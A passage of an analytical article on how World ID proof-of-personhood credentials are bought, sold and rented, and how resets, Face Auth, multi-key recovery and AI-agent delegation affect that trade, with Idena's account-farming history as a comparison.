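In May 2023 the company admitted that some World IDs had ended up in strangers' apps. It told The Block that it had adjusted the in-person sign-up and replaced static QR codes with dynamic ones. Dynamic codes normally expire after a short time, so a picture of one can't be used days later, as a picture of a static code can. The company's spokesperson did not describe how it had adjusted the sign-up.

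The change would have made long-distance orders more awkward. But a buyer can still show a fresh code over a video call, and a recruiter who lends out a phone doesn't need to send a code. Recruiters in Berlin were lending out phones the following spring, about ten months after the change.

Staff in Berlin questioned people in the queue, possibly on their own initiative rather than under company policy. The questions probably screened out recruits who did not know what an Orb was, but not those whose recruiter had taught them a sentence or two. Operators who earn a commission on every sign-up also have little reason to question people closely.

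### Taking back a World ID

In March 2023, Worldcoin's *Humanness in the Age of AI* argued that letting people recover a proof of personhood helps deter them from selling it. World ID 2.0 introduced resets at an Orb in December 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds face biometrics, major consumer platforms in digital ID upgrade*. Worldcoin's *Introducing World ID 2.0* explains that someone who has lost control of their World ID can return to an Orb, which immediately expires the old ID and lets them verify a new one. They can do this only once every 14 days, according to Worldcoin's developer page *World ID Reset*.

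Re-issuance works well against theft, because the victim wants the World ID back and the thief cannot supply the right iris. The project's whitepaper also argued that re-issuance makes buying a World ID impractical, since the seller can take the money and then cancel the ID.

A simple illustration shows when that argument works. Suppose a buyer collects a reward r as soon as they have the account, and a further reward g each month for as long as it lasts. Let s be the monthly chance that the seller has not reclaimed it. The buyer can expect g·s in the first month, g·s² in the second and so on, so they should pay at most:

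r + g·s + g·s² + g·s³ + … = r + g·s/(1 − s)

The value of r could be about $94, the value of a Berlin sign-up in spring 2024, or $3, the value the same grant would have had in April 2026. The $10 monthly reward is hypothetical, and the calculation ignores changes in the token's price and the cost of finding sellers.

| Monthly chance that the seller has not reclaimed the account (s) | Highest price if r = $94 | Highest price if r = $3 |
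|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $284 | $193 |
| 0.50 | $104 | $13 |
| 0 | $94 | $3 |

Berlin recruits received at most €50, or about $54, so their recruiters could have paid them in full and still made money even if every recruit had gone straight back to an Orb. Re-issuance lowers s but does not change r, so it could not have ended that trade. It is much more effective with the smaller grant, because nearly all of the account's value then lies in later months.

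The company can lower r by paying the grant more slowly, as it did in some markets in 2022. In Berlin in 2024, new users got the whole grant within a day, even though resets had become available by then and slow payment would have helped most. But r also includes anything else a buyer can finish before the seller reaches an Orb, such as casting a vote or buying concert tickets.

How well re-registration deters sales depends on the sellers. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Vitalik Buterin expected it to make sales much less credible, but only once the protocol was widely known and Orbs were easy to reach. Until then, he thought, most people offered $30 to hold up a QR code and scan their eyes would do it. He thought the free token would help by giving people who had enrolled for somebody else an obvious reason to go back.

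That reason has weakened as the token's price has fallen, and the credential may not yet be useful enough to justify the trip. By April 2026, 18 million people had used theirs 150 million times, about eight times each, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Buterin also warned that buyers might threaten sellers who cancel.

An attacker with someone's leaked iris data might also try to have that person's World ID re-issued, according to *Compressed to 0*, a study of the Idena network by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman. The attacker would need advanced equipment to fool the Orb's sensors, and still wouldn't get the money in the victim's wallet.

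### A second claim after a reset

A reset gives the user a new World ID with a new private key and therefore new nullifiers. *World ID Reset* confirms that the user can then repeat an action meant to be limited to one per person.

At one reset every 14 days, a person could get a new World ID about 26 times a year and sell each one to a buyer who wanted only a quick reward. The reset rules would also let a banned user visit an Orb and return unrecognized, although World's product page advertises that one account per person makes bans meaningful.

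The developer page recommends asking people to verify again at intervals. WLD grants worked this way, with each grant, issued every two weeks, counting as a new action. In another example, a social network renews its verified badges every 30 days. Someone who resets their World ID could briefly hold two badges but could renew only one. Repeated checks work well for anything that continues over time, but they help little with a vote or a welcome bonus, because the second claim may be complete before the next check.

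World published this advice before its April 2026 upgrade, which lets people replace a lost key while keeping the same identity. Fewer people should now need a reset, but anyone who resets may still get new nullifiers.

### Checking the face or the iris

Face Auth targets people who buy accounts. According to a company press release in The Manila Times (2024), the user takes a selfie, and the app compares it on the phone with the picture the Orb took at enrolment. World had announced a face check with World ID 2.0, but the phone first needed to have that picture. Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) states that the project had previously deleted this data by default. Many early users would presumably have had to return to an Orb before they could use the feature.

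The Face Auth pilot began on 19 September 2024 in selected locations, according to The Block's *Worldcoin testing facial recognition for its World App* (2024). The company presented it as a defence against anyone who "steals (or purchases) someone's phone", according to Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*. It should stop a buyer who has the phone but is no longer in contact with the seller, if the application asks for the check. In May 2026, World's product page listed Face Auth as available but said only that "some apps may request" it.

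A willing seller can pass the Face Auth check whenever a buyer needs it. If the seller has kept the phone, the buyer forwards the request, and the seller approves it and takes the selfie. If the buyer has the phone, the two have to meet. In both cases the check works as designed, because the face belongs to the person who enrolled, even though that person may be acting on someone else's instructions.

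Still, keeping sellers on call is difficult enough that Maoli, the dealer in crypto accounts, avoided platforms that demand a face scan at every login. A site that requires Face Auth each time is therefore a much harder target than one that requires it once.

A buyer might also try to fake the selfie instead of relying on the seller. In April 2026 Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, predicted in TechRadar's *‘The face thing is probably going to break’* that AI would eventually be able to defeat face recognition. He was talking about Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking an iPhone, and making the case for the Orb. He also called Face ID "really good for authentication", which is what Face Auth does, so he might object to applying his prediction to his own product.

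In July 2023, Buterin thought that biometric checks on ordinary hardware might work for only another one or two years. His concern seems to apply to Face Auth, which World launched as a pilot fourteen months later. The Orb supplies a trustworthy reference picture, but the selfie comes from an ordinary phone that the buyer may control, so a forger would attack the selfie.

A second iris scan at an Orb would be far harder to fake. Dock's *Inside World ID* (2026) summarises a February 2026 discussion in which Ajay Patel, head of World ID at Tools for Humanity, and digital identity specialist Kim Hamilton Duffy considered sending people back to a device to confirm their identity for high-risk uses. A repeat scan would stop deepfakes and buyers who cannot find the seller, but not a buyer who pays the seller to return. It would also be too much trouble for an ordinary login. In May 2026 World was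 still telling users that they need to verify at an Orb only once, so the company does not appear to require repeat scans.

The same discussion covered expiry dates, partly because irises change with age. TechRadar describes a World ID as lasting a few years, like a driving licence. An expiry date several years away would do little to deter buyers. In the illustration above with s = 0.95, the monthly rewards are worth $190 if the account never expires, about $160 if it expires after three years and about $87 if it expires after one.

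### Several keys for one account

The April 2026 upgrade lets owners add and revoke keys and name an optional recovery agent in case they lose every key, according to Coinlive. Someone whose phone has been stolen should now be able to revoke its access without visiting an Orb. Dock reports that Patel wanted World IDs to be hard to pass around and shared only through explicit delegation.

The effect on sales depends on who set up the account. A seller who enrolled on their own phone could keep a spare key and lock the buyer out without anyone travelling to an Orb, which would lower s. A careful buyer would insist on removing the seller's other keys first.

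Someone who enrolled on a recruiter's phone can't use the backup to recover their World ID, because the recruiter created the account and controls the passkey, Google login or Apple login that, according to World, protects the backup. These recruits, who made up much of the known trade, can still get their World ID back only by visiting an Orb.

### Renting, and what happened at Idena

Buterin distinguished selling an ID from briefly renting it out for use in one application. Re-registration does not prevent renting, because the owner wants the renter to succeed and still has the ID afterwards. He thought renting was harmless in some cases. For example, the right to collect one day's free tokens should cost about as much as the tokens. Renting is much more serious in voting, because anyone with enough money could rent enough IDs to form a majority.

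One defence is a voting system called MACI, which lets people secretly replace a vote they have already cast, so a vote buyer cannot be sure of getting what they paid for. But this fails if the buyer has controlled the key since registration, as a recruiter who lends out phones does.

Buterin suggested two stronger remedies. Applications could run entirely inside a multi-party computation, so that nobody could prove to a buyer what they had done there. Or four randomly chosen local people could jointly register each newcomer, so that no buyer could secretly supply the key. World uses multi-party computation to compare iris codes, but that does not hide a user's actions from a buyer. Its published sign-up steps still involve only the user, a phone and an Orb.

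Idena is the best-documented example of what can happen when accounts become hard to sell but remain easy to rent. It launched in August 2019. Every one to three weeks, it asked all its members to take a test at the same moment, with two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, so hardly anyone could keep up more than two accounts.

Idena also locked a fifth of each account's earnings as a stake. Withdrawing the stake destroyed the account's verified status, so a buyer had to worry that the seller would withdraw it right after the sale. Re-issuance similarly lets sellers ruin what they have sold. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that the stake undermined account trading during the period they studied.

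Operators instead paid people to solve the puzzles and kept the private keys, in some cases using altered software that hid the key from the solver. An account typically earned between $2 and $14 every few weeks, and the operator kept part of that. One Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts. The 23 entities that controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022 also controlled how almost half the rewards were distributed. Three of them together had about 19% of the accounts.

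Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so a finding that damages Idena is easier to believe coming from them. Blockchain transfers do not show how many members operators had exploited, because a voluntary pool and one run by a boss with hidden keys leave the same records.

The percentages don't apply to World. Idena had only about 6,000 accounts after 18 months, so a single operator with 1,400 could matter a lot, whereas 40% of World's Orb-verified users would be more than 7 million people. An Idena account also needed a continuously running computer to earn its full rewards, which gave pools a legitimate advantage.

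In other ways, World is more exposed than Idena. Idena's operators had to bring their workers back every few weeks, while a World ID needs one scan and then works wherever Face Auth isn't required. Investigators could also trace Idena rewards from many accounts to a single wallet. They could look for the same pattern in WLD transfers, but votes and logins made with rented World IDs leave no such trail. If World required Face Auth everywhere, it would probably end up closer to Idena's position, with fewer accounts for sale and more people paid to show their faces.

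The company responds to such worries in *Humanness in the Age of AI*. It concedes that people could lend their credentials to bots, but argues that 1,000 bot accounts would require 1,000 people willing to verify them consistently. This is a good argument against spam in which one person uses a script to open a million accounts. Very large frauds are also hard to hide, because a million fake accounts would need a million visits to an Orb.

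A thousand accounts is not many, though. At the costs and pace that the reseller in Kenya described, a single site could have supplied that many in ten days for about $12,000. The word "consistently" also applies only if applications keep checking who is using an account, and most of the cost disappears if they don't. The post acknowledges that recovery and authentication do not fully prevent collusion.

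### Banks and AI agents

Some newer uses of World ID change what a renter has to ask for. Users can store details from a passport's chip and prove, without giving their date of birth, that they are old enough to join a dating app, for instance. Biometric Update reported that the company moved further into identity checks in April 2026 with a face-based service called Selfie Check. Banks usually need to know a customer's name, and Dock lists banking among the uses where a government identity may be appropriate.

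An owner who rents out a World ID for this kind of bank identity check has their own name attached to whatever the renter does next. That should raise the price and deter some people. It won't end the practice, because people already let others use bank accounts in their own names, as the man jailed in Singapore did.

Delegation to AI agents, however, makes misuse harder to detect. At the same launch, World introduced Agent Kit, which lets a service check that a program is acting for a verified human. Many people will have good reasons to use it, such as having software book a table or compare prices. But once it is normal for programs to act with a human's authorisation, automated behaviour will no longer be a sign of misuse. A World ID owner could authorise an agent run by a stranger, and the site would have trouble distinguishing this from ordinary use. A face check during authorisation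 would not help, since the owner would pass it.

How much a renter gains depends on what the authorisation allows. Duffy argued in the discussion with Patel that agents should have their own credentials, narrow permissions, a record of what they did and a quick way to cut them off. One tool described in UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* lets developers require human approval before a particular step, such as a large payment. A renter would then need the owner to be available to approve each of those steps, much as with Face Auth.

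Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, was also building a product called Human Principal, with World ID as one of its first planned partners. According to UC Today, using the two together would let a service set limits per verified human, however many agents that person runs. If the limit were 100 free requests a day, someone who rented a thousand World IDs would still get 100,000. But the renter would have to pay a thousand owners, and couldn't afford to pay each more than their 100 daily requests are worth.
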